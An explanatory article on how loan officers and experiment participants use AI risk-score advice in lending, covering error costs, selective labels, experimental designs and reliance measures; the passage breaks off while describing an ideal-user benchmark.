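# How people use AI advice in lending and other high-stakes decisions

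## What happens when a person decides on a loan with AI advice?

A lender has to judge whether a loan applicant will pay the money back. Many lenders first have a statistical or machine-learning model estimate the risk. An employee then makes the final decision, using the estimate as advice that they can follow or not. Hospitals, courts and employers use similar arrangements when they want a machine's prediction but want a person to decide. How well this works depends a good deal on how people treat the advice. Researchers in behavioural economics and human-AI interaction have run many experiments on that question using loan decisions.

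"AI advice" means a model's prediction or recommendation that a person sees before making the final decision.

### One application

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for 10,000 dollars to buy a van. The form records income, existing debts, the size and length of the loan, and how the electrician has handled earlier loans. A file on a private borrower can be that short. The loan profiles shown to people in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) have eleven features, including income, loan amount and whether the applicant has a credit history. Files on companies are much longer. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes those at the Austrian lender Erste Bank, which contain financial statements, the purpose of the loan, collateral (property the bank can claim if the borrower does not pay), risk assessments,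 and comments from the account manager who prepares most of the file.

The electrician's data go into a model that the bank has fitted to its past loans with known outcomes. The traditional model is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a sum *s*, and converts *s* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the electrician, *s* is −1.5, which gives a risk score of 0.18. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default, meaning fail to repay the loan. If the model is well calibrated, about 18 of every 100 applicants with this score will default. Cometa, in *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, associates logistic regression with traditional banks, and ensembles of decision trees and neural networks with fintech lenders. The newer models are often harder to explain.

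The bank turns the score into a recommendation by setting a cut-off, here about 14%. The electrician's score of 18% is above it, so the screen shows "refuse". The screen may also show an explanation, which is information about why the model gave this output. For example, it might list irregular income and a short credit history as the factors that counted most against the electrician.

Now the loan officer, the employee who approves or refuses applications, reads the file and the advice. The electrician has mentioned a two-year maintenance contract, signed last week with a housing company. The form has no field for that. Economists call this kind of knowledge soft information: things about a borrower that are hard to record as data, such as an impression from an interview. If the officer thinks the contract brings the real probability of default down to 10%, approving the loan makes sense,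 and the officer overrides the recommendation. An officer who has heard many such stories may shrug and refuse. (A real officer could also ask for more documents, or offer a smaller loan. Leave those options aside.)

### How lenders use AI in 2026

Credit-scoring models are now common in banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks use AI for some purpose, and it listed credit scoring among the uses. How much a person is involved in the decision depends mostly on the loan. In *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) summarised what 13 banks told its supervisors, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The banks said the models support human decisions, except on small retail loans, which they automate "sometimes" according to one slide and "often" according to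 another. Larger and riskier applications get more human attention.

The "human in the loop" that banks like to mention may do much less than weigh each case. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, the human only explained decisions to customers who asked. At fintech lenders, according to Cometa, a model typically decides within minutes, and people often see only the cases it escalates. Bank Director's *What Every Bank Should Know About AI in Lending* describes a similar range of products: some flag risk, some recommend terms, and some issue the approval themselves. Only the first two kinds advise a person. Legal duties of human oversight also apply.

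None of the 13 banks used generative AI to score borrowers in 2025, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. Lenders have used language models mainly for paperwork. Before a bank lends to a company, someone normally writes a credit memo, which sets out the borrower's finances for whoever makes the decision. McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit risk* describes tools that gather the information, analyse the financial figures and draft sections of the memo. A portfolio manager then reviews the draft together with an estimated confidence level. S&P Global (2026), which sells such a tool, advertises a similar "confidence ratio" and citations that let an analyst trace the company's data back to the source. Such a draft may contain no score, but it is still a kind of advice because the reader learns about the borrower from facts the tool selected.

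Some systems do more than draft. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) presents a language-model system for small business loans that advises a human underwriter to "fund" or "reject", and colours the words in the financial report green or red according to which decision they supported. Voboril's narrower prototype at Erste Bank extracts rules from the bank's lending policy and checks each application against them. In a trial on 11 real applications, it flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew of and found others that reviewers had overlooked. It also raised false alarms, so a person has to check what it flags.

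Speed is a large part of AI's appeal to banks. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania usually takes 30 to 60 days to close a commercial loan and cut this to seven days in a pilot, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). But in the survey behind McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, most banks said that progress with generative AI had been slower than they expected. Banks that let AI score borrowers and draft memos often have not updated their own rules to match, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported in October.

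### Two errors and what they cost

The officer can go wrong in two ways: by lending to someone who defaults, or by refusing someone who would have repaid.

The lender pays for most of the first error, because it loses whatever part of the money it cannot recover. The borrower ends up with a damaged credit record and may lose the van. The second error mainly hurts the applicant, who has to do without the loan or borrow elsewhere on worse terms. The lender also misses a profit, but will probably never know it, because nobody can observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan they never received. The officer personally loses no money either way. But the bank's records show who approved a loan that defaulted and don't show which rejected applicants would have been good customers, which gives officers a reason to be more cautious than the bank's own figures warrant.

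Suppose the bank earns 1,000 dollars if the electrician repays and loses 6,000 if not. (Of the 10,000 it lent, it gets 4,000 back from early instalments and the sale of the van.) If *p* is the probability of default, the bank's expected profit from lending is

(1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × 6,000 = 1,000 − 7,000*p*

The bank neither makes nor loses money by refusing, so lending is worthwhile only when its expected profit is above zero. This is true when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%, which is why the officer's screen shows that cut-off. The bank would expect to lose 260 dollars on the electrician at the model's estimate of 18%, but to make 300 dollars at the officer's estimate of 10%.

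In general, the break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If better collateral cut the bank's loss to 3,000 dollars, the cut-off would rise to 25% and the advice for the same electrician with the same score would be "approve". The advice therefore combines a prediction about the borrower with a business judgement about costs, and an officer can disagree with either. The formula also counts only the bank's money and leaves out what the van is worth to the electrician.

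These unequal costs make the share of correct decisions a poor measure of success. Imagine 100 applicants for the same loan, ten of whom would default. A bank that lends to everybody decides correctly in 90 cases. It earns 90,000 dollars from the good loans and loses 60,000 on the bad ones, for a profit of 30,000. If the bank instead follows its model's advice, it turns down 25 applicants, eight who would default and 17 who would repay. It then decides correctly in only 81 cases, but it earns 73,000 dollars and loses 12,000, which about doubles its profit to 61,000.

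With riskier applicants, accuracy becomes a misleading measure of lending decisions. If 20 of the 100 applicants would default, lending to everybody is correct 80% of the time but loses 40,000 dollars, while refusing everybody is correct 20% of the time and loses nothing.

### Good and bad reliance on the advice

Four terms describe what the officer does with the recommendation. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For the electrician's loan this gives eight possible cases:

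| Advice | If given the loan, the electrician would | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | repay | appropriate: bank earns 1,000 | underreliance: bank misses 1,000 |
| Approve | default | overreliance: bank loses 6,000 | appropriate: bank avoids the loss |
| Refuse | repay | overreliance: bank misses 1,000 | appropriate: bank earns 1,000 |
| Refuse | default | appropriate: bank avoids the loss | underreliance: bank loses 6,000 |

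Overreliance can mean a bad loan or a lost customer, and one costs six times as much as the other. Counting how often people overrely ignores this difference, as does counting correct decisions. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders were starting to fear a form of overreliance called "automation complacency", in which bored employees no longer notice the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

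The table classes advice as right or wrong by what the borrower would go on to do, which the officer cannot know. Suppose 100 applicants all have the electrician's score of 18%. If the score is accurate, 82 of them would repay, so the advice to refuse would count as wrong 82 times. It is still good advice, because a bank that lent to all 100 would lose 26,000 dollars. An officer who overrode every one of these recommendations would have an excellent record of "appropriate reliance" while losing the bank money. Anyone who measures reliance formally has to choose between judging advice by the outcome and judging it by what was sensible beforehand.

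He and colleagues define the ideal in a way that leans towards the second: people should follow the advice when the AI is more capable than they are, and not when it is less capable. For the officer, knowing about a maintenance contract sometimes counts for more than the patterns in thousands of past loans. The hard part of relying on advice appropriately is recognising when it does.

The fourth term, complementarity, means that the person and the AI together get better results than either would alone. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, ten of whom would default, the bank made 61,000 dollars by following the model on every application. If the officer would have made 45,000 without the model, the pair has to beat 61,000 to achieve complementarity. Suppose the officer accepts every "approve" but overrides 11 of the 25 refusals, and ten of those applicants repay while one defaults. The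 bank gains 10,000 dollars and loses 6,000, which brings the total to 65,000, so the pair has achieved complementarity. If the officer approves one more applicant who defaults, the total falls to 59,000. That is less than the model would have made alone, even though the share of correct decisions has risen from 81% to 89%. Because a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, the officer's overrides increase the total only if more than six of every seven applicants approved this way repay.

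### A clear risk and a clear benefit

The first reason He and colleagues give for studying loans is that adopting AI advice there carries "a clear risk and a benefit". Good advice can help the person deciding make a profitable loan or avoid a default, and it saves some time on the file. The risk is that the advice is wrong and accepting it leads directly to a loss. By contrast, a listener who takes a bad song suggestion from a music service loses three minutes, and can hardly say what a "wrong" suggestion would be.

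An officer who ignores the advice gives up its benefit whenever the model is right. Refusing every doubtful applicant only replaces a visible loss with one that falls mostly on the applicant. The officer knows what kind of outcome is at stake, but still has to use the score, the file and whatever the electrician said about the contract to guess how likely this advice is to be wrong.

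## Why do researchers use loan decisions to study reliance on AI?

He and colleagues give three reasons for testing people on loans: following AI advice has a clear risk and benefit, most lay people know the setting, and earlier researchers in behavioural economics and human-AI collaboration had used it too. These reasons are partly true. Convenience probably matters at least as much, because anyone can download loan data, a file fits on one screen, and a participant can get through dozens of files in twenty minutes.

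### Five pence for a right answer

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment received £4 for taking part and another 5p for each correct decision on ten loan applications. Following bad advice therefore cost them 5p each time, and a perfect record was worth an extra 50p.

The flat rate is a bigger problem than the small sum because it in effect rewards the share of correct decisions rather than profit. A participant misses out on the same five pence whether they approve a bad applicant or refuse a good one. Someone who wants the bonus should therefore approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay, even if there is a 30% chance of default. The electrician's bank, with its cut-off of 14%, would expect to lose 1,100 dollars on that loan.

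A study of reliance can use less realistic loan decisions, as long as the AI's advice helps on average and sometimes hurts. To arrange this, He and colleagues hand-picked ten loan applications so that their model was right on seven. In a pilot, 20 people judged the same ten without AI and got about 60% right. Someone who always follows the model therefore does a little better than the average person in the pilot, but still gets three applications wrong.

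Researchers could also study reliance on AI with trivia questions. Loan decisions add a scenario in which mistakes clearly matter, but it is hard to know how seriously participants take it when their own stake is 5p.

### How well lay people know lending

Most adults have some idea of what a loan is and why a lender might say no. Judging who deserves one is harder. Half of the ten applications in the pilot were creditworthy and half were not, so a coin would have got 50% right, and people beat the coin by about one answer in ten. (The pilot was tiny, and the cases included three that the model got wrong, so it may understate what people can do with ordinary files.)

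Participants don't claim much expertise in lending. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 732 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and asked them to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. On average, they called themselves between "slightly" and "moderately" familiar with lending. The loan participants in a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), rated their familiarity higher, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they also gave themselves 5.1 for the criminal justice system and 4.8 for machine learning, so these ratings probably don't mean very much.

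This kind of research works better when participants understand the task somewhat but aren't already good at it. People who judged loans well would have little reason to take advice, and people who couldn't interpret the application at all could only follow the AI or ignore it. Most lay participants seem to fall between these extremes with a loan application, whereas they couldn't interpret a chest X-ray.

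### What the earlier research was about

He and colleagues cite only one paper on behavioural economics, *Behavioral Economics and Marketing in Aid of Decision Making Among the Poor* (Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2006). It is about the choices poor people make for themselves, such as whether to open a bank account, save, or sign up for benefits. Bertrand and colleagues argue that poor people have much the same biases as everyone else but less room for error, so small obstacles, such as a long form or a trip to the bank, can do them a lot of harm.

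Researchers came to loan decisions through a field experiment in South Africa. A lender mailed about 60,000 letters to existing customers, offering short-term loans at randomly chosen interest rates, and varied other details of the letter. Customers were more likely to take a loan when the letter showed one example of a loan and its repayments than when it showed four. This difference was as large as the effect of cutting the monthly interest rate by more than two percentage points. A photograph of a woman in the corner of the letter raised take-up among men.

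The experiment is a weak precedent for the loan-approval task because its participants were borrowers deciding whether to borrow, rather than lenders using advice to decide whether to lend. It is still good evidence that small details of presentation change financial decisions, which a bank might consider when designing the screen that shows a risk score.

Precedent in human-AI research is a sounder reason to use loan decisions. He and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, which has a condition much like their own design, and an earlier study by two members of their team. Sharing a task should make results easier to compare, but the loan tasks in these experiments differ. Green and Chen asked for a probability of default between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, while He and colleagues asked for "credit worthy" or "not credit worthy". The two teams also used different datasets, and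 a correct answer means something different in each.

### Quick, cheap and easy to mark

He and colleagues note that because the loan decision rests entirely on eleven features, they could ask participants which three mattered most to them and compare the answers with the features that mattered most to the model. Researchers could not do this with a company's file of financial statements and account managers' comments. The decision is also yes-or-no, so researchers can count how often people side with the AI.

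Short loan files also keep experiments short. Participants in the 2021 study made 30 decisions or 40 predictions in sessions that averaged 19 minutes, including the tutorial and surveys, which is less than 40 seconds per case. They earned $3, and those making predictions could earn up to $1 more for accuracy, so the 1,100 people in the loan part cost at most $4,400 before fees. It would be much harder to find and pay a similar number of loan officers.

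Known outcomes let researchers pay people for good estimates. In 2019 Green and Chen scored each one with the formula

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. They paid five cents times the score. This is called a Brier score, and it rewards honesty. Someone who believes that the risk is 20% can expect a score of 0.84 by answering 20%, 0.80 by answering 0%, and 0.75 by answering 50%. In money, though, the honest answer is worth 4.2 cents and the lazy answer of 0% is worth 4.0. Over 40 such loans, honesty earns the participant an extra eight cents.

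### Repaid, or merely approved?

Green and Chen took their loan data from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender that posted anonymised records on its website. The company issued 421,095 loans in 2015, and Green and Chen kept the 206,913 that borrowers had either paid off or defaulted on. These loans averaged about 15,000 dollars, and 25.9% of them, roughly 53,600, ended in default. Those defaults are 13% of all the loans issued that year, but the final default rate depends on what happened to the other 214,000 loans.

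He and colleagues used a much smaller file from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to make predictions from them. An Analytics Vidhya tutorial on what appears to be the same data describes 614 applications to Dream Housing Finance, a home-loan company that wanted to automate its eligibility checks. The company approved 422 of them. The data include each applicant's income, credit history, gender, and marital status, among other details, and the company's decision, but not whether borrowers repaid their loans.

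| | Lending Club loans, as used by Green and Chen | Kaggle set, as used by He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 206,913 finished loans | 614 applications |
| Features shown to participants | 7 | 11 |
| What makes an applicant "good" | the borrower repaid | the company approved the loan |
| Share of "bad" applicants in the data | 26% | 31% |
| What is missing | everyone who was refused | repayment, for everyone |

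Models trained on the Kaggle set therefore learn to imitate a lender's decisions. In *Predicting Loan Eligibility Approval Using Machine Learning* (2024), Guangxuan Chen trained eight kinds of model on it and describes the task as capturing the patterns of the manual approval process. The best model matched the company's decision in 85% of test cases, while approving every applicant would match it in about 69% of the full data.

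Advice therefore counts as wrong if it differs from Dream Housing Finance's decision, even when that decision was a mistake. Suppose the company was too cautious and refused a self-employed applicant who would have repaid. If the AI recommends approval and a participant agrees, both are wrong by the answer key, and the participant is counted as overrelying on the AI, although a bank that took the same advice would have made money. He and colleagues can still observe whether people change their minds after seeing the advice, and what makes them do so. But their measure of overreliance counts how often people followed advice that differed from one company's past decisions, and nobody knows which of those applicants would have defaulted.

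### The applicants who never got a loan

Repayment is the better measure of whether a loan decision was right, but it can be observed only for people who received the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They use the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

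In the earlier example, the bank turned down 25 of its 100 applicants, eight who would have defaulted and 17 who would have repaid. Borrowers repaid 73 of the 75 loans in its records and defaulted on two. The default rate in the records is under 3%, but it would have been 10% if the bank had lent to all the applicants. Anyone who uses the records to check the bank's decisions will find the two loans it should have refused but not the 17 it should have made.

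Now the bank tests a new model on its old applications. If the model would have refused one of the 75 borrowers, the bank can look up whether that person repaid. But if the model would have accepted ten of the 25 people the bank refused, the bank has no repayment records for them. As far as it can tell, all ten might have repaid and brought in 10,000 dollars, or all might have defaulted and cost it 60,000. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes running into this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company could use its records to check whether a stricter model was right, but not a more lenient one.

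Approved borrowers who look similar on paper can't reliably show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because loan officers also use soft information that isn't on the form. Suppose two electricians submit identical forms, but one also tells the loan officer about a signed maintenance contract. The officer lends to that one, who repays, and refuses the other. The repayment records then include only the electrician with the contract, so a model fitted to them will treat both as safe.

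A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. If a bank randomly chooses which applications its officers get AI advice on, it can estimate how much the advice improves or worsens their decisions, once it has decided how bad each kind of error is. D'Amour explains this result in a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The trial also narrows the range of estimates for how well the AI would do on its own, but some uncertainty remains.

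The consequences are milder for Green and Chen's experiment. Every loan they showed had a known outcome, so they scored the answers correctly. But Lending Club had already screened these borrowers, so the participants never saw anyone it had turned away. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a high risk score for a borrower whom one lender found acceptable. They might respond differently to a high risk score for a hopeless application.

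### Why not bail or medicine?

Outcomes can be missing in other fields too, so this problem is no reason to study another kind of decision instead of lending. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson discuss lending alongside medical testing, where a doctor decides whom to test and a model predicts who would test positive. If the doctor orders no test, the result is missing, just as repayment is missing for a refused applicant. An unsure doctor can often order the test, though, while a lender can find out for sure whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. A disease is also usually present or absent when the doctor decides, whereas a borrower may default because of a divorce two years later, which no one could have predicted from the application.

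The main drawback of using medicine in these experiments is that lay people cannot do most medical tasks. A study of how people use advice on scans, for example, needs doctors, whose time is expensive.

Pretrial release is the closer alternative to loan decisions for this research, and Green and Chen studied both. In 2019 they ran the same procedure on loans and on the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. About 30% of those defendants missed their hearing or were arrested again. The two outcomes are about equally hard to predict. The loan model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer 71% of the time. The corresponding figure for the pretrial model is 66%.

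Loan data were easier to sample than the court records. Green and Chen could draw a simple random sample of loans, but to protect defendants' privacy, they could show only defendants whose displayed details matched those of at least two other people in the data. The court records included each defendant's race, but the Lending Club file had no demographic information, so they could test for racial bias only in the pretrial setting.

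A good prediction also settles more of the decision in commercial lending than in pretrial release. A judge who knows that a defendant has a 30% risk of violating the terms of release still has to weigh that against the defendant's liberty, and reasonable judges will disagree. A commercial lender can at least ask which decision makes money. In 2021, Green and Chen deliberately gave up this advantage by describing the loans to participants as government loans for home improvement, which are meant to help people on low incomes as well as to be repaid. As a result, neither of their settings had a single correct decision. This suited their question of whether a risk score changes how people weigh risk against other aims. It also made the task less like existing practice, since they knew of no government that used risk scores for such loans.

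### What the laboratory leaves out

In both He and colleagues' experiment and Green and Chen's loan task, participants saw the same features the model used. They could weigh those features differently, but they had no extra information from an interview, a phone call to an employer or a maintenance contract. So even if lay participants' overrides usually make decisions worse, overrides by a loan officer with such soft information might not.

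Study participants have no manager and aren't lending a real lender's money, so nobody holds them accountable for their decisions. A loan officer who fears blame for a default may be too cautious, or may follow the model so the decision is easier to defend.

Past loans also let researchers give participants feedback without the usual delay. The Lending Club loans ran for three or five years, so an officer who made one might wait that long to learn how it ended. In one version of their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen told participants the outcome right after each prediction, which they acknowledged nobody could do in practice.

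These gaps don't all bias the results in the same direction. Tiny stakes may make people lazy and more willing to follow the AI. The lack of soft information makes overriding the AI look less useful than it can be at a bank. Fear of blame could make a real loan officer more or less likely to follow the AI.

Green and Chen concede that their results do not describe how experts make real decisions, but their 2021 paper defends using lay participants, partly on the ground that professionals have many of the same weaknesses. They cite studies in which financial professionals were more prone than lay people to loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) and to priming (letting an earlier cue sway a later choice). More experience did not protect the professionals from priming. These findings count against the idea that training makes people immune to bias, but the studies were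 not about following a model's advice. The evidence Green and Chen cite on that subject is mixed. Experts in one study used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people did, while experts in another overrode some of the algorithm's mistakes.

Researchers also point out that lay participants in earlier experiments with very similar procedures behaved much as judges do with real risk scores. This support is more direct, but it comes from courts. Whether it carries over to lending depends on how loan officers behave, which researchers have to study at lenders.

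Researchers' most practical argument is that a laboratory study can be done before a system is put to use. The best evidence would come from professionals using the system at work, but it often arrives only after the system has been running for years and has affected many people. A laboratory study can be useful even if lay people don't behave exactly like loan officers. If a certain way of showing a risk score misleads a thousand people on Mechanical Turk, a bank has good reason to test it on some of its own officers, with old applications, before using it on customers.

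## How do experiments measure whether people follow AI advice well?

Suppose a participant in a loan experiment refuses a loan after the AI recommends refusing it. The advice may have changed the participant's mind, or the participant may have been about to refuse anyway. The final decision is the same in both cases, so most researchers also find out what people would have decided without the advice.

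### Answering twice

In a two-stage design, a participant reads the loan file and decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. If the participant switches from "approve" to "refuse", the researcher can be fairly sure the advice caused the change, although a second look at the file may have contributed.

Before AI advice existed, psychologists developed the design to study how people use advice from each other. These "judge-advisor" experiments go back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A standard review of this research, Bonaccio and Dalal's *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006), describes the judge as the person who receives the advice and must decide what to do with it. For example, a judge might estimate the distance between two cities, see an advisor's estimate, and then revise their own. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel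 and colleagues reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. They found that laboratory experiments like these formed one body of work, while field research on advice inside organisations formed another.

Most research on AI advice has followed the laboratory tradition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used two or more stages, and four showed the advice from the start, though some of those four also included a two-stage version.

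There are good arguments for showing participants the advice from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions, such as when a loan officer's screen opens with a risk score, nobody records an independent human judgement first. They also warn that people may cling to a first answer because they have already given it, which would make the advice look less influential than it is in real work. But if only the final answer earns a bonus, participants can give a careless first answer because they know help is coming, which makes the advice look more useful than it is.

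When participants don't answer before seeing the advice, researchers need a control group to estimate what they would have answered. Green and Chen used both methods in 2019. Some of their participants gave an estimate before seeing the risk score and again afterwards. For those who saw the score immediately, the starting point was the average estimate that people without a score had made for the same loan.

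*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions. If the AI recommends approving an application that 40% of the control group approved, the advice can raise approval by at most 60 percentage points. If 70% of the people who saw the advice approve, the increase is 30 points, or half of the possible change. The method gives a rate for the group but can't identify who changed their mind. The study also counted any shift away from the advice as zero, so chance shifts away from it could not cancel out chance shifts towards it.

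### When the answer is a percentage

When people estimate a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates a risk of 30%, sees a risk score of 50% and ends at 40% has moved 10 of the possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the score and 1 if they copy it. It is negative if their estimate moves away from the advice, and above 1 if it overshoots.

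The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it can be extreme when the two are close. With a first estimate of 48%, advice of 50% and a final estimate of 55%, it is 3.5. Green and Chen, who use nearly the same formula, therefore dropped every case in which the first estimate and the advice were less than five percentage points apart. A group average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it may mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half copied it.

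A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is. To find out whether people's estimates improved, researchers can use the Brier score, with which Green and Chen calculated their bonuses. If the real probability of default is *p* and someone answers *q*, the average score works out at

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

The participant controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the score rewards honest estimates. Nobody can avoid the middle term. Even a person who knows that a borrower's risk is exactly 30% will average only 0.79, because the borrower either defaults or doesn't.

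The participant who moved from 30% to 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5 whether or not the move helped. The move raised their expected score from 0.71 to 0.74 if the loan's real risk was 50%, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.78 if the real risk was 30%. Nobody can observe the real risk of a single loan, so researchers have to average the scores over many loans to see whether such moves help.

Green and Chen then place the average score with advice on a scale where 0 is people's average score without advice and 1 is the model's average score. Suppose people average 0.76 alone and 0.79 with advice, while the model averages 0.80. The result is 0.75, because the advice gave people three-quarters of the improvement they would get by always copying the model. A value above 1 would mean complementarity.

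### When the answer is yes or no

A person who can only approve or refuse can't move halfway towards the advice. For such decisions He and colleagues report four shares:

- The **agreement fraction** is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI's advice.
- The **switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice.
- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice. It is the share of these in which the person switches.
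- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice. It is the share of these in which the person holds firm.

The two "relative" measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use them, as do newer experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people get advice from several AIs at once. Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases in which the participant's first answer and the advice agree. If a participant first chooses to approve, the AI recommends approval and the participant then approves, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the participant instead refuses, against both the AI's advice and their own first answer, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the right word.

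In a hypothetical experiment, a participant judges ten loans with advice from an AI that is right on seven of them. The participant's first answer differs from the advice on five loans, and the AI is right on three of those five.

| Number of loans | First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | keeps the answer | right |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | keeps the answer | wrong |
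| 2 | wrong | right | switches | right |
| 1 | wrong | right | holds firm | wrong |
| 1 | right | wrong | holds firm | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | switches | wrong |

The participant ends up agreeing with the AI on eight of the ten loans, so the agreement fraction is 8/10. They switch on three of the five disagreements, so the switch fraction is 3/5. Relative AI reliance is 2/3, because they accept two of the AI's three corrections, and relative self-reliance is 1/2. Their accuracy rises from 6/10 to 7/10, but they would also have got seven right by copying the AI.

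Published definitions differ enough to change these figures. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Taken literally, that definition gives 3/10 here instead of 3/5. The participant followed wrong advice on two loans, which is overreliance in the plain sense. Schemmer and colleagues would count only one of them, because on the other the participant had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. They think the difference matters ethically, because the AI does no such harm by repeating a person's mistake as it does by leading them to abandon a right answer.

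Researchers who show the advice from the start can't make that distinction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) instead sorts final decisions into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. In the ten-loan example, the participant followed right advice six times and wrong advice twice, and overrode right and wrong advice once each. The study measures appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that are correct, which is 7/10 here. This is easy to compute, but the participant already agreed with five of the eight "followed" recommendations.

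Schoeffer and colleagues show why accuracy needs a rate of following the advice next to it, and the other way round. With an AI that is right on seven loans out of ten, a person who follows it on exactly seven may score anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven. Someone who picks them at random will average 58%. In general, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and a person follows it with probability *f* without any idea of when it is right, their expected accuracy is

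*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

As long as the AI is right more than half the time, this never exceeds *a*. People who can't tell good advice from bad therefore can't be expected to beat the AI, however often they follow it. They do best, on average, by always following it. The participant in the example followed the AI on eight loans. Choosing those eight at random would have produced 6.2 right answers on average, so their score of seven suggests some ability to spot bad advice.

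### Few disagreements, unequal mistakes

It is very weak evidence, though. The participant overrode the AI on two loans and was right to do so on one of them. Someone who picked two of the ten loans at random would override at least one wrong recommendation 53% of the time.

Most experiments on reliance have this problem, because a reasonably good AI makes few mistakes for people to catch. In He and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on three loans, so each participant's relative self-reliance was based on at most three cases. Cases where the participant made the same mistake as the AI didn't count, and a participant who made all three mistakes had no score. The results were therefore noisy, with standard deviations for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance mostly above 0.4, when the highest possible value in a large group is about 0.5. With about 61 people in each condition,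 the averages for two conditions have to differ by roughly 0.16 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Researchers can get more informative cases by including more AI mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, and chose 16 reviews for each person so that the AI was right on eight and wrong on eight. Their model was right on 86% of reviews in general, so it was much less accurate in the experiment than usual. Participants weren't told its accuracy, but anyone who noticed how often it was wrong had good reason to stop following its advice. Recruiting more people is safer, but it makes only the group averages more precise, so a bank still couldn't reliably judge any one officer from the results.

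All of the yes-or-no measures also give every mistake the same weight, but a default usually costs a lender far more than a missed customer. The two loans on which the participant overrode the AI illustrate this, using the earlier bank's figures of 1,000 dollars earned on a good loan and 6,000 lost on a bad one. If the participant refused both applicants against advice to approve, they avoided one default and missed one good customer, leaving the bank 5,000 dollars better off than if they had copied the AI. If they approved both against advice to refuse, the bank is 5,000 dollars worse off than if they had copied it. Accuracy and all four measures are the same in both cases.

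### What would an ideal user do?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the usual definition of appropriate reliance is flawed because it can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose an AI is right on 80 loans out of 100. An officer follows 18 of its 20 wrong recommendations and rejects five of its 80 right ones, which leaves 77 correct decisions. Since 18 of the officer's 23 mistakes came from following the AI, the main problem appears to be overreliance. But the officer would have got 80 decisions right by following the AI every time, which suggests underreliance.

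One proposal is to compare people with an ideal user who sees the same loan file, the same AI advice and the person's first answer. The ideal user knows how often the AI and the person are each right on loans that look like the current one, but not how any particular loan will turn out. When the AI and the person's first answer disagree, the ideal user picks whichever has the better expected payoff.

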